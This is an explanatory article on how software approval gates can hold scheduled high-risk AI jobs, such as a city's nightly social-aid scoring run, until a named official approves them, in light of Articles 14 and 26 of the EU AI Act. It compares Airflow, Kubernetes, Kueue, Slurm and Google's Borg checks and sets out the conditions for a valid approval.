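# Software approval gates for automated AI jobs and the evidence they produce under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

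## What Article 14 requires and what an approval gate does

An approval gate is a software check that keeps an automated job from running until a person with authority has approved it and the approval is on record. Such gates are relevant to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act) because Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, the category subject to the Act's strictest requirements. An organisation that runs such a system overnight, with nobody watching, needs a way for people to oversee it, and an approval gate is one possible way.

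Suppose a city uses an AI system to score applications for social aid. Every evening at 18:00, a job with 1,200 applications enters the queue, due to run at 02:00. A job is a unit of automated work that a computer system starts without a person launching it each time, and the scheduler is the software that determines when and where jobs run. Without a gate, the scheduler starts the job at 02:00, and the case handlers find 1,200 scores in the morning. Nobody decided that this particular run should go ahead, because the job runs on a schedule that someone set up perhaps a year earlier.

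With a gate, the scheduler also requires the recorded approval of a named official, the approver, before it starts the job at 02:00. If the approver refuses the job or goes home without looking at it, the case handlers have to work without scores in the morning. That is a real drawback for an office with 1,200 applications waiting, but it also means the job no longer runs by default when nobody acts.

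The gate does not change the model, its scores, or how case handlers use them. One approval covers all 1,200 applications, and the approver gives it before any scores exist.

### Provider and deployer

The AI Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers, both defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If the city bought its scoring system from a software company, the company would be the provider and the city would be the deployer.

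One organisation can be both provider and deployer. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so the city would also owe the provider's duties if its own staff had built the scoring system. In the example, they did not, and the city has only the deployer's duties. Because the city runs the scheduler, the gate will probably be the deployer's responsibility, while much of Article 14 concerns the provider's.

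### Why the scoring job is high-risk

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so the city first has to determine whether it has one. The Act lists the relevant uses in *Annex III*, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Point 5(a) covers systems for public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. Scoring applications for social aid clearly fits that description.

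The lawmakers' reason, given in the Act's preamble (*Recital 58*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), is that people who apply for this kind of help usually depend on it and are in a weak position relative to the authority that decides. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview adds that often nobody can find out why an AI system made a particular prediction, which makes it hard to tell whether an applicant for a public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged.

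The city's system is probably high-risk even if its scores only put the applications in order and a case handler still decides each one. The draft examples of high-risk systems on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include one that ranks applications for income support when money or staff time is short, because the ranking affects who gets help and when. They also include one that only makes a recommendation to a case handler. A tool that only indicates which office should assess an application falls outside point 5(a), since it never evaluates eligibility, and one that translates applications falls within it but qualifies for an exemption.

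That exemption, in Article 6(3) on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, covers listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. It never applies to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation. It is hard to see how a model could score applicants for social aid without profiling them.

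The gate also does not take the job out of the high-risk category. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. In borderline cases, human involvement can be evidence that a system's task is only preparatory, but a provider cannot get a system exempted simply by adding a human step. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gave 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation on the draft, with formal adoption to follow. On this point, however, the draft mostly just applies the wording of the Act.

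### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The consolidated text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Paragraph 1 sets the general requirement that the design of a high-risk system, including its interface, must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. This requirement concerns how the system is built, so it falls first on the software company. On any ordinary reading of "in use", the city is using the system both during the 02:00 run and at nine in the morning, when a case handler opens an application and sees a score beside it.

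Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, above all those that remain despite the Act's other requirements. This covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the city, a foreseeable misuse might be a housing office using the social-aid scores to rank its own waiting list. Because the paragraph ties oversight to reducing these risks, an official who approves every job unread is hardly providing it, however complete the record of approvals.

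Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build measures into the system before it goes on the market if this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

An approval gate could arrive by either route. The software company could ship the scoring system with an approval step built in. Or it could tell the city, in the instructions for use, to have an official approve each run, and the city would then set up the gate in its own scheduler. In a third and possibly common case, the city's IT department adds a gate that the provider's instructions do not mention. Read literally, paragraph 3 does not cover this gate, because it covers only measures that the provider has built or identified. The gate may still help the city with its own duties as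 a deployer, but the software company could not rely on it to meet Article 14.

The Act gives no scale for judging how much autonomy is too much. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), offers one in a guide that is not legally binding. With a "human in the loop", a person validates each action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts on its own and a person can reverse the action. AESIA generally recommends the human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when the volume is high, because damage to people's rights can be hard to undo. Its guide includes a worked example close to the city's job, in which a system proposes an amount of aid for each family and a public official validates the proposals one at a time.

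The city's gate is much coarser than that. A person approves the run, but individual applicants' scores pass through without anyone looking at them. If the city wants the kind of oversight AESIA describes, case handlers will still have to provide it in the morning, application by application, in addition to the gate.

Paragraph 4 is the most concrete part of the Article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

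- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. If the city's model does badly with self-employed applicants, the approver ought to know that before releasing a batch full of them.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. The text singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, which is what the city's scores are. AESIA suggests a test mode in which the system makes deliberate errors, to see whether the staff catch them, and would keep it out of live operation.
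- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available for that. Somebody has to know what a score of 62 means. At 18:00 the night's scores do not exist yet, so this ability matters more for the case handlers than for the approver.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or else disregard, override or reverse its output. A refusal at the gate is a decision not to use the system that night. Overriding one applicant's score is a different act, and the gate has no part in it.
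- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar. The gate works before the start. If the approver learns at 02:10 that the input file was the wrong one, the city needs some other means of stopping the job.

The city could divide the five abilities among the approver, the case handlers and the on-call technical staff, because the paragraph does not require one person to have them all. Each person would have to be given what they need for their part.

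Paragraph 5 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by comparing, say, a face with a database, typically at a distance and without the person taking an active part. Systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be are not covered. Before the deployer acts on an identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each have verified and confirmed it separately. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. It covers acting on a result that the system has already produced, not permission to run the system. Article 14 therefore does not require the city to have two approvers for its social-aid job. The city may well want two anyway, and the software would then need a way to make sure that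 they are different people.

None of Article 14's five paragraphs mentions an approval gate, a scheduler or an approvals log (the ordered collection of approval records that a gate produces). The Act requires logging elsewhere, but the only specific forms of oversight it prescribes are the stop function and the rule for biometrics. A gate is therefore one possible measure, and having one does not by itself show that the city meets the Article.

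### What the city must do as deployer

Article 14 mostly covers what the provider must make possible. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. Paragraph 1 of that article requires the city to take technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the system in line with the instructions for use. If the software company's instructions require an official to approve each run, the city breaches its own legal duty when a job runs without approval, and the gate is the technical measure that should have prevented it.

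Paragraph 2 requires the city to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A night-shift operator who can click "approve" but must wake a superior before refusing lacks that authority in practice. A department head has the authority, but lacks support if the request arrives at 18:00 with no summary of what has changed since the day before and there is nobody to ask. The scheduler would not detect either problem, because it only checks for a valid approval.

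Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The city can therefore choose who approves, by what time and in which software. It must still meet its other duties, including keeping the system's automatic logs for at least six months under paragraph 6.

### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies to the city yet. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for systems on the Annex III list, and many guides and papers, including some from 2026, still give that outdated date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems such as the city's,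 and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The lawmakers explained that technical standards were not ready, and neither were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. One of the missing standards, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, bears directly on approval gates. AESIA listed it as still under development in December 2025. Official guidance on the obligations was also missing. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) noted in May that the Commission's draft dealt only with classification and that guidance on the obligations would follow. The amending regulation calls for guidelines on provisions including Articles 14 and 26, and asks the Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others.

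The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service before the starting date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model came into service anywhere in the Union, so it can also cover an older product that a city installs in 2028. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems were exempt until then.

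The regulation sets the 2 August 2030 deadline in its paragraph on systems already on the market or in service, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also links the date to those systems. The law firm Cooley's table of deadlines lists it as though it were the new date for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. If the date covers only those older systems, a new type of scoring system that goes into service in 2028 has to meet Article 14 as soon as it is in use.

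## How a scheduler holds a job until a person approves it

The city's scheduler has to hold the scoring job for up to eight hours, from 18:00 to 02:00, while it waits for approval, without tying up machines that other jobs need. It also needs a fixed rule for nights when nobody answers. Widely used schedulers have features that can do this, although developers built several of them for other purposes, and some have settings that treat a missing answer as approval.

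### The states of a job

The job is submitted when it enters the queue at 18:00, and the scheduler immediately puts it in the held state. An approver can then approve or refuse it. If no one answers by the start time, the job expires. The scheduler dispatches only approved jobs, which means it assigns each one a machine and starts it. A job is finished when it has run to its end.

The gate needs three rules, given here in pseudocode. An approval record is the stored entry for one decision.

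```
when a job arrives:
    job.state = HELD
    notify the approvers

when an approver decides:
    add an approval record to the approvals log
    job.state = APPROVED or REFUSED

when the start time arrives:
    record = latest approval record for this job
    if the approvals log is unavailable:  job.state = HELD, alert on-call staff
    else if there is no record:           job.state = EXPIRED
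    else if the record is a refusal:      job.state = REFUSED
    else if valid(record, job):           job.state = DISPATCHED, start the job
    else:                                 job.state = HELD, alert the approver
```

The function `valid` tests whether someone with the necessary authority approved exactly this job and whether the approval still stands. The third rule reads the approvals log and ignores the state the scheduler saved earlier, because an administrator or a faulty script could set that state to "approved" without any official having made a decision.

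Suppose the official opens the request at 18:40, reads the summary and approves the job. The gate adds a record to the log and the job moves from held to approved, but it does not start until its scheduled time of 02:00. The scheduler then looks up the record, the validity test passes, and the job starts. The job finishes by 02:30, with all 1,200 scores ready.

On another evening the official is off sick and nobody has arranged a replacement. At 02:00 the job is still held, the scheduler finds no approval record, and the job expires. If a deputy clicks "approve" at 07:45, that should not revive the job, because it would then run during office hours, perhaps with an outdated input file, while case handlers are working on the same applications. Somebody has to resubmit the job and get a new approval.

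Refusal and expiry both leave the office without scores, but they are worth distinguishing. A refusal means an official made a decision, while ten expiries in a row probably mean nobody is reading the requests.

### Where to put the check

The pseudocode checks for an approval at the start time, but a scheduler can run checks at other points too.

| Place of the check | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
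|---|---|---|
| At submission (18:00) | A job with forbidden settings, or from an account with no right to submit it | A job that changes, or loses its approval, between 18:00 and 02:00 |
| At admission to the queue (from 18:00) | A job that nobody has approved yet, for hours if necessary | A job that changes after admission |
| Just before start (02:00) | A job with a missing or withdrawn approval, or one that differs from what the approver saw | Bad scores, which do not exist yet |
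| Before the outputs take effect (from 02:30) | Scores that look wrong, before a case handler sees them | Anything the job did while it ran, such as sending letters |

A check at submission gives the fastest feedback. If the job names last month's model, the person who submitted it finds out at 18:00 and can correct it before going home. But in the eight hours before the job runs, the software company might install a model update, a colleague might replace the input file, or the official might hear about a data error and withdraw the approval. A scheduler that checked only at 18:00 would still run the job, with an approval for a different model or input file, or with no approval at all.

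The scheduler should therefore repeat the check at 02:00, when the job is in its final form. If the check fails then, the city usually loses the whole night's run because nobody is there to fix the problem. Doing both checks adds little time, since each takes a fraction of a second.

If the check comes after the job runs but before its outputs take effect, the approver can see the results. The job would write its 1,200 scores to a holding area, and an official would release them to the case handlers in the morning. If 900 applicants had landed in the lowest band, the official could notice before releasing the scores. This is somewhat closer to the human in the loop that AESIA recommends, although one person would still release 1,200 scores at once. The system would already have processed the applicants' data, so this check cannot replace the earlier ones if the objection is to running the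 model at all.

### An approval step in Apache Airflow

Apache Airflow is open-source software that runs workflows on a schedule. A workflow's author writes it as a set of tasks and specifies which tasks must wait for others. Version 3.1 introduced human-in-the-loop operators, ready-made tasks that pause a workflow until a person responds. According to Apache Airflow's *Human in the Loop (HITL) Operators*, these operators are for modelling approval steps and manual decision points inside automated pipelines.

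The ApprovalOperator fits the city best. It offers two options, Approve and Reject, and would sit between the task that collects the applications and the task that scores them. When the workflow reaches it, Airflow stores the request, lists it on a page of required actions and can notify the approver, for instance by emailing a link to the request.

A waiting job uses almost no resources. According to Apache Airflow's *HITLOperator (Human-in-the-loop)*, since version 3.3 the scheduler has managed these tasks in a separate state, `awaiting_input`, in which they occupy no worker. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 relied on a separate background process to watch for the answer, and an approved job could not continue if that process was down. With the newer design, the city has one fewer component to keep running overnight.

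The author can limit the wait with a setting called `response_timeout`, a length of time counted from the start of the approval step. With an eight-hour timeout, the official has until 02:00 if the step begins at 18:00, or until 02:30 if collecting the applications delays it to 18:30. Without a timeout, the request stays open until somebody answers it.

When the time runs out, the result depends on the default answer the author chose. If the default is Reject, as in the official example, an unanswered request counts as a rejection and the scoring does not start. If there is no default, the approval task fails, and the scoring task normally does not start either. But Apache Airflow's published source code for the operator accepts any available option as the default, including Approve. With that setting, Airflow approves the job at 02:00 even if the official never opened the request. Reviewers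 should check this setting first, because the workflow still contains an approval step and on most nights looks just like a working gate.

When a person rejects a job, Airflow still marks the approval task as successful. It then skips only the tasks directly after the approval step, unless the workflow's author has changed a setting. Later tasks follow their own rules, which can let a task run even if the one before it did not. Suppose the last task in the city's workflow has such a rule and sends the latest scores to the case handlers. After a rejection, that task might send yesterday's scores again.

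An approval takes effect immediately. If the official approves at 18:40, the scoring starts at about 18:40 unless the author has added another task that waits until 02:00. The approval step does not run again after that wait, so the author would also have to add a second check.

The author can list the people who may respond, and Airflow then accepts answers only from them. It stores the request's title and text, the chosen option, anything typed into the form, the time of the response and the user who gave it. These details make up much of an approval record. But the recorded user may not have clicked anything, because Airflow also accepts answers through a programming interface. A guide from Astronomer, which sells a hosted version of Airflow, includes a script for answering all of a workflow's pending requests from the command line. The script is convenient for a team with many requests,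 but a script running under the official's account could approve the job every evening at 18:01.

### An optional step or a check on every job

The author of an Airflow workflow decides whether it has an approval step. Anyone with permission to edit the workflow can delete the step, change the default to Approve or add themselves to the list of approvers. A colleague who writes a second workflow with the same scoring model can leave the step out, perhaps without knowing that the first one has it. The city could then show that the first workflow waits for approval, but not that every run of the scoring model does.

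The alternative is a platform check, which the people who run the scheduler set up once and which applies to every job of a given kind, whatever the job's author intended. For evidence, the choice between a platform check and optional steps matters more than any difference between products. If a regulator asks whether the model can run without approval, the city with a platform check can show one rule and the list of people who can change it. If approval were an optional step in each workflow, the city would have to go through every version of every workflow that was ever live.

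Airflow's cluster policies can help enforce an approval requirement. Astronomer's *Airflow cluster policies* describes them as rules that let administrators centrally control what workflow authors can do, such as requiring tags on every workflow. Apache Airflow's *Cluster Policies* explains that a policy can mark a workflow as non-compliant, which stops Airflow from loading it. The city could write a policy that rejects any workflow in which the scoring task has no approval step before it, or in which that step defaults to Approve. Such a policy inspects the workflow when Airflow loads it and does not check whether a person approved tonight's run, so the city would need both the policy and the approval step.

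### Kubernetes and Kueue

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. It runs them in pods, its smallest unit of work. Every request to create or change something in the cluster goes through a central API server, which can check the request before accepting it. Kubernetes calls this stage admission, although in the city's terms it is a check at submission. Admission suits a platform-wide rule because cluster administrators configure it and job authors do not have to cooperate.

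Administrators can write an admission check in two ways. With a webhook, the API server sends the request to a separate service and waits for a reply allowing or forbidding it. The time limit for that reply can be set from 1 to 30 seconds and defaults to 10, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. No official can review a batch of applications in 30 seconds, so a webhook can look up an existing approval but cannot wait for a new one. To use only a webhook, the city would have to get approval before submitting the job.

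The second way is an admission policy, a rule that the API server evaluates itself. The rule can check the request, the old and new versions of the object and some settings stored in the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, administrators can choose whether a violation blocks the request, produces a warning or is only recorded in the audit log. The last option lets the city try a rule for a few weeks and see what it would have blocked. A policy can require the job to carry an approval number, but looking that number up in an approvals log outside the cluster would require a webhook.

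Users can sometimes bypass even a platform check. Administrators can limit a webhook to objects with certain labels, but the Kubernetes project warns that users can then avoid the webhook by changing the labels. If the city's check applied only to jobs labeled "high-risk", a job without that label would not be checked.

Kubernetes can hold a job with scheduling gates. A gate is a named entry on a pod, and as long as a pod has at least one, the scheduler does not look for a machine for it. Kubernetes introduced the feature, according to its *Pod Scheduling Readiness*, because pods that lacked an essential resource kept the scheduler busy unnecessarily. A gate works just as well for a pod that lacks an approval. The pod can wait for hours in the `SchedulingGated` state, and the city's own software removes the gate at 02:00 after checking the approvals log.

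A pod can get a gate only when it is created, either from the person who submits it or from a webhook that modifies the request during admission. If the official withdraws an approval after the gate has been removed, the city therefore has to delete the pod. A scheduling gate also has no approver attached to it, so anyone with permission to edit the pod can remove the gate by resubmitting the pod's description without the gate. An admission policy could prevent this by comparing the old and new versions of the pod and rejecting a removal by any account except that of the city's gate software.

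A complete gate on plain Kubernetes would thus need a webhook that adds the scheduling gate to every scoring pod, a second check that the gate is there, a policy that protects it, and a small program that removes it when the time and the approval are right. The second check is useful because webhooks that modify requests run in no fixed order, and a later one can overwrite what an earlier one did. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* therefore recommends checking the result after all modifications.

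Kueue, an add-on that manages queues of jobs on Kubernetes, comes closer to a ready-made gate. It reserves a share of the cluster's capacity for a job, then waits for the queue's admission checks. Kueue's *Admission Check* defines four states for a check: Pending (not finished), Ready (passed), Retry (cannot pass at the moment) and Rejected (will not pass in the near future). Kueue admits the job only when every check is Ready. Some checks are built in, and an organisation can write others by following Kueue's *Develop an AdmissionCheck Controller*. A check for human approval would stay at Pending until an official answers, then change to Ready or Rejected.

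If the check stays at Pending from 18:00 to 02:00, the scoring job keeps its reserved capacity for eight hours without using it. If the check changes to Retry, Kueue releases the capacity and, after a delay that the check can set, puts the job back in the queue. The city could use Retry every half hour until the official has answered, or submit the job later in the evening.

Kueue also has two documented gaps. It can currently admit a job without waiting for a queue-wide check if the job has no resource flavor, Kueue's term for a type of machine or capacity. When an administrator adds a new check to a queue, jobs that Kueue has already admitted continue without it. Neither gap is likely to matter on an ordinary night, but the city should test the first gap before relying on the gate.

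### Slurm

Slurm is a scheduler common on research clusters and supercomputers. Its administrators can install a submission plugin, which is code that Slurm runs on every new job, whichever command the user typed. According to Slurm's *Job Submit Plugin API*, the plugin can change the job's settings or reject the job. Slurm also calls the plugin when somebody modifies an existing job, so a rule can cover changes made after submission.

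The plugin cannot wait for a person, for much the same reason that a Kubernetes webhook cannot. A plugin written as a script blocks most of the controller's other work while it runs, and Slurm's developers want it to finish as quickly as possible. The job has to wait under a hold instead, which sets its priority to zero so that it cannot start. Slurm's manual page for *scontrol*, the command that places and releases holds, distinguishes two kinds. The job's owner can release a user-hold, but only a privileged user can release an admin-hold. An approval gate needs an admin-hold, because the person who submitted the scoring job could release a user-hold and let it run.

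The release command also accepts a job name instead of a number, and then tries to release every job with that name. If three nights' jobs were waiting under the name "social-aid-scoring", one command could release all three. The city's gate should therefore release jobs by number.

Slurm can run the second check at 02:00 in a prolog, a script that runs when Slurm allocates machines to a job or just before the job starts on them. Slurm's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* states that the effect of a failed script depends on where it runs. If the script fails on the computing machine, Slurm takes that machine out of service for new work and returns the job to the queue, normally in the held state. A missing approval would therefore keep a machine out of service until someone restored it. If the script fails on the controller, Slurm only returns the job to the queue, which suits a gate better, although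 the job would presumably try again soon unless something holds it. Interactive jobs, which a person starts and follows live, cannot return to the queue, so Slurm cancels them.

### When the check itself breaks

The approvals log may be unreachable at 02:00 because of a network fault, a full disk or an expired certificate. The pseudocode above fails closed, meaning that it blocks the job in that case, whereas a gate that fails open would let the job run.

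The products differ in their defaults. Kubernetes admission webhooks and policies fail closed unless an administrator changes the setting. Gatekeeper, a widely used policy tool for Kubernetes, fails open by default in version 3.17 and relies on a later audit to find what got through, according to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*. A city that installed Gatekeeper and assumed the Kubernetes default would have a gate that lets jobs through whenever Gatekeeper is down. Kueue fails closed, but a missing or inactive check makes the whole queue inactive, which also holds up jobs unrelated to social aid. If somebody breaks or deletes Slurm's submission script while Slurm is running, Slurm keeps using the last version that worked, but it does not start with an invalid script.

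Failing open with a later audit is reasonable for programs that run for months, because the audit can find them while they are still running. The scoring job takes half an hour, so an audit at 06:00 would find 1,200 finished scores that nobody had approved, and the only remedy would be to keep the case handlers from using them.

However, failing closed means that a small fault in one component can stop legitimate work. Kubernetes (2022) suggests that critical controls fail closed, while less critical ones may fail open. For the city, the approval check on the scoring job is critical and should fail closed, while a check that adds a cost-centre label can fail open. A webhook that adds a scheduling gate can also fail open, but only if a separate fail-closed check rejects pods without the gate. Otherwise, a pod submitted during an outage has no gate and cannot get one afterwards.

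If technical faults cause the gate to block three nights of scores in its first month, someone will propose switching it off. A gate that fails closed therefore needs a reliable approvals log, and probably an on-call technician who can fix faults before morning.

### Google's check on its own jobs

Google has for years run a platform-wide check of this kind on Borg, the system that runs its own software. Borg runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the check, which is meant to prevent any one employee, or anyone who has taken over an employee's account, from accessing user data alone.

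Every service on Borg must have a policy for the code and configuration that may run under its name. By default, the policy has three requirements. Google must be able to trace the program back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The code must come from a specified place in Google's repository, which generally means that at least one engineer other than the author has reviewed it. The configuration, including individual command-line settings, must have gone through the same review. Changes to the policy also need review, so an engineer cannot quietly relax the rules for their own service.

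When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy before issuing the certificate that the job uses to identify itself to other services. It does this even if the person is authorised to deploy the service. Linking the check to the certificate is also a good idea for smaller organisations. If the city's database released the applications only to jobs with a certificate from the gate, a scoring job that started without approval could not read them.

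The check has two modes. Deploy-time enforcement blocks a job that breaks the policy. Continuous verification only monitors. At least once a day, a program checks whether the jobs that have started comply with the current policies and alerts the owners of any that do not. In rare cases a service can opt out of enforcement with a justification, but verification still covers its jobs, so the service is effectively in audit-only mode. For the city, daily verification would have the same weakness as Gatekeeper's audit, because the scoring job would finish long before the next check.

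Google's experience is also a reason not to stay in monitoring mode for long. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) report in *How Google Does It* that the company began with dry runs, which showed what the rules would have blocked without blocking anything. The operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects from the start, after brief monitoring to confirm that the rules are correct. Lees and Chuvakin also favour a central team that controls the route to production and sets rules for whole parts of the organisation, so that they apply to new projects automatically.

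In an emergency, a developer can set a flag that bypasses enforcement, for instance to repair an outage with code that nobody has reviewed yet, or because the check itself has failed. This override makes it more practical to use a check that fails closed. The developer must give a justification, which the system logs with the details of the job and a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

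The city could copy this almost unchanged, with the notices going to the head of the benefits office and the data protection officer. Deciding when to use it is harder. A missing night of scores is seldom an emergency, because case handlers can work through applications in the order they arrived, but a backlog of emergency heating payments in January might be.

Kubernetes also includes an example of an override, in which the API server does not contact the webhook for users with a special "breakglass" permission. The webhook therefore cannot record the override, and the city would have to get that record from the API server's audit log. Google's version is better for evidence because the log entry is part of the procedure.

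Google's check is a limited precedent for the city's gate because it confirms that people have reviewed the code and configuration but does not require anyone to decide whether a particular run should go ahead. If the city's model and settings stayed the same for a month, a single earlier review would let the scoring job pass such a check every night, whatever the input file contained. Google also exempts some work from human review before deployment, notably the iterative development of machine learning code, and relies on other controls for it.

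## What makes an approval valid

The function `valid`, which the scheduler calls at 02:00 before it starts a job, tests six conditions. For an approval `a`, a job `j` and the time of the check `t`:

```
valid(a, j, t) =
      a.digest = digest(j)                        the approval is for exactly this job
  and a.approver in role_list(class(j), a.time)   the approver held the required role
  and a.approver not in submitters(j)             somebody else submitted the job
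  and t < a.expiry                                the approval has not expired
  and not revoked(a, t)                           nobody has revoked it
  and uses(a) < a.max_uses                        it still has a use left
```

An approval is valid only if all six conditions hold. Even an approval from the head of the benefits office is invalid if the model has changed since it was given. The AI Act doesn't list these conditions. They come from security practice and from older laws on payments, trading and electronic signatures, none of which covers the city's scoring job.

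### The job digest

The digest ties an approval to one job. The gate feeds a description of the job's code, model version, settings and inputs into a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character string however large the files are. Changing a single digit in the files produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct another job with the same string.

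At 02:00 the gate computes the digest again. If the software company has updated the model since the approval, the digest differs and the gate holds the job. Without this check, an approval of version 4.2 would also release version 4.3.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same technique to AI agents that need permission for individual actions. The software it describes first puts each action into a standard form, since the same settings in a different order would otherwise give a different digest. It then generates the approver's screen from that form and labels any explanation by the agent as untrusted. The summary that the city official reads should likewise come from the description used to compute the digest, because otherwise the official could approve a submitter's note that doesn't match the job.

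The description must identify files by their content. If it identifies the model only as "latest", the company can replace the model without changing the digest. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) recommends tying a tool's identity to its version, a hash of its interface description and the registry it came from, and rechecking the policy when something changes. The scoring job must also read the same copy of the applications that the gate used for the digest. If it reads the live database at 02:00 instead, the digest describes a file the job never uses.

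EU payment law contains a similar rule. Under *Article 5 Dynamic linking*, part of the technical standards on customer authentication, the payer must be able to see the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either invalidates it. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. The European Banking Authority's website includes a question about how that could work for a file with thousands of account numbers. A digest would solve the technical problem, because one string can cover 1,200 applications as easily as one, but it would not show that anybody had read them.

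### Identifying the approver

Two of the conditions concern the approver, so the gate first has to establish who approved. US rules on electronic records and signatures (21 CFR Part 11) have addressed this problem since 1997 by setting out when the Food and Drug Administration (2024) accepts an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one.

Each signature must be unique to one person, and nobody else may ever use it. The organisation must verify the person's identity before issuing the signature. A non-biometric signature needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. It must take at least two people working together to use somebody else's signature. Anyone who signs several records in one continuous session needs all the components for the first signature but only one for each later signature.

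A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Every display or printout must include these details. The signature must also stay linked to its record, so that nobody using ordinary means can remove, copy or transfer it to falsify a record.

The city's gate should not count a request that the data protection officer signs as "reviewed" as an approval. Each signed approval could also contain the job digest. An approval copied from Monday's job would then not be valid for Tuesday's, because the digests differ.

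Part 11 is less strict about logins than newer rules. It accepts a code and a password, and a fake login page can collect both at once. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication*, which sets security rules for cloud services used by the US government, requires multi-factor login that resists phishing. A hardware key that responds only to the genuine website would meet that requirement and suit an official who approves jobs from home.

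### The role list and the submitter

After the login, the gate checks whether the approver is on the list of people who may approve this class of job. Without this check, anyone with an account could release the scores, including a trainee in the parks department.

Broad roles are a poor basis for the list of approvers. Surapani and colleagues note that a role such as "support assistant" covers permissions that should vary from case to case. In the city, "manager" would include people who have never seen the scoring system. Since Article 26 requires competence, training and authority, the city could list only people who have completed the training and remove them when their training lapses. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, reports from about a dozen assessments that teams often consider an organisation chart sufficient evidence. Sharma looks for evidence that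 includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide and an escalation route.

The gate should determine the class from the program and model in the job. If the submitter could choose it, somebody could file the scoring job under "statistics" and have a team leader release it. The test uses the role list as it stood at the time of the approval, so an official's earlier approvals remain valid after they change departments, unless the city revokes them.

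The approver must also be someone other than the submitter, a rule security specialists call separation of duties. Otherwise, a technician who wanted to try a new setting on real applicants could submit the job and approve it a minute later. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces the explanation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security catalogue that separation makes it harder for one person to abuse their privileges without an accomplice. Separation also helps catch honest mistakes, since the person who attached the wrong file is probably the least likely to notice.

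The approver of a nightly job has to be someone who did not change what the job will run. Comparing the approver with the submitter does not check this, because a service account submits the city's job at 18:00 and the official who approves it is always a different user. The function `submitters` should return everyone who has edited the code, settings or schedule since the last approved version, along with anyone who submitted the job by hand. It should also identify people by something like a personnel number, because a technician may have both an ordinary and an administrator account.

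The NIST text adds that violations can span several systems. For example, a technician who has no approval rights in the gate but can edit the role list in the staff directory can add a friend or a second account to that list. Somebody outside the technical team should therefore have to confirm changes to it.

### How long an approval lasts

A permission can be right when someone gives it and wrong a few hours later. Surapani and colleagues call this authorisation decay, and point out that an expiry time only partly prevents it, because a permission can remain valid after the task it was meant for has ended. The test therefore also checks whether the permission has been revoked and counts how many times it has been used.

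The official's approval for tonight might expire at 03:00, which leaves an hour in case the machines are busy at 02:00. Without an expiry time, a job delayed by an outage could start during office hours.

Suppose the official hears at 22:00 that the export has mixed up monthly and annual incomes. The approval is still within its time limit, so the official has to revoke it. One person should be able to do this even if the city requires two to approve, because losing one night's scores to a mistaken revocation does less harm than wrongly releasing a run that can affect 1,200 applicants. The gate must check for revocations when the job is due to start. If it checked only a signed file that travels with the job, the signature would still be valid after the revocation and the gate would let the job run.

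Stolen credentials are another reason to revoke an approval. Part 11 requires organisations to deactivate lost or stolen cards and tokens. The city would also have to revoke any approvals given with a card after it went missing.

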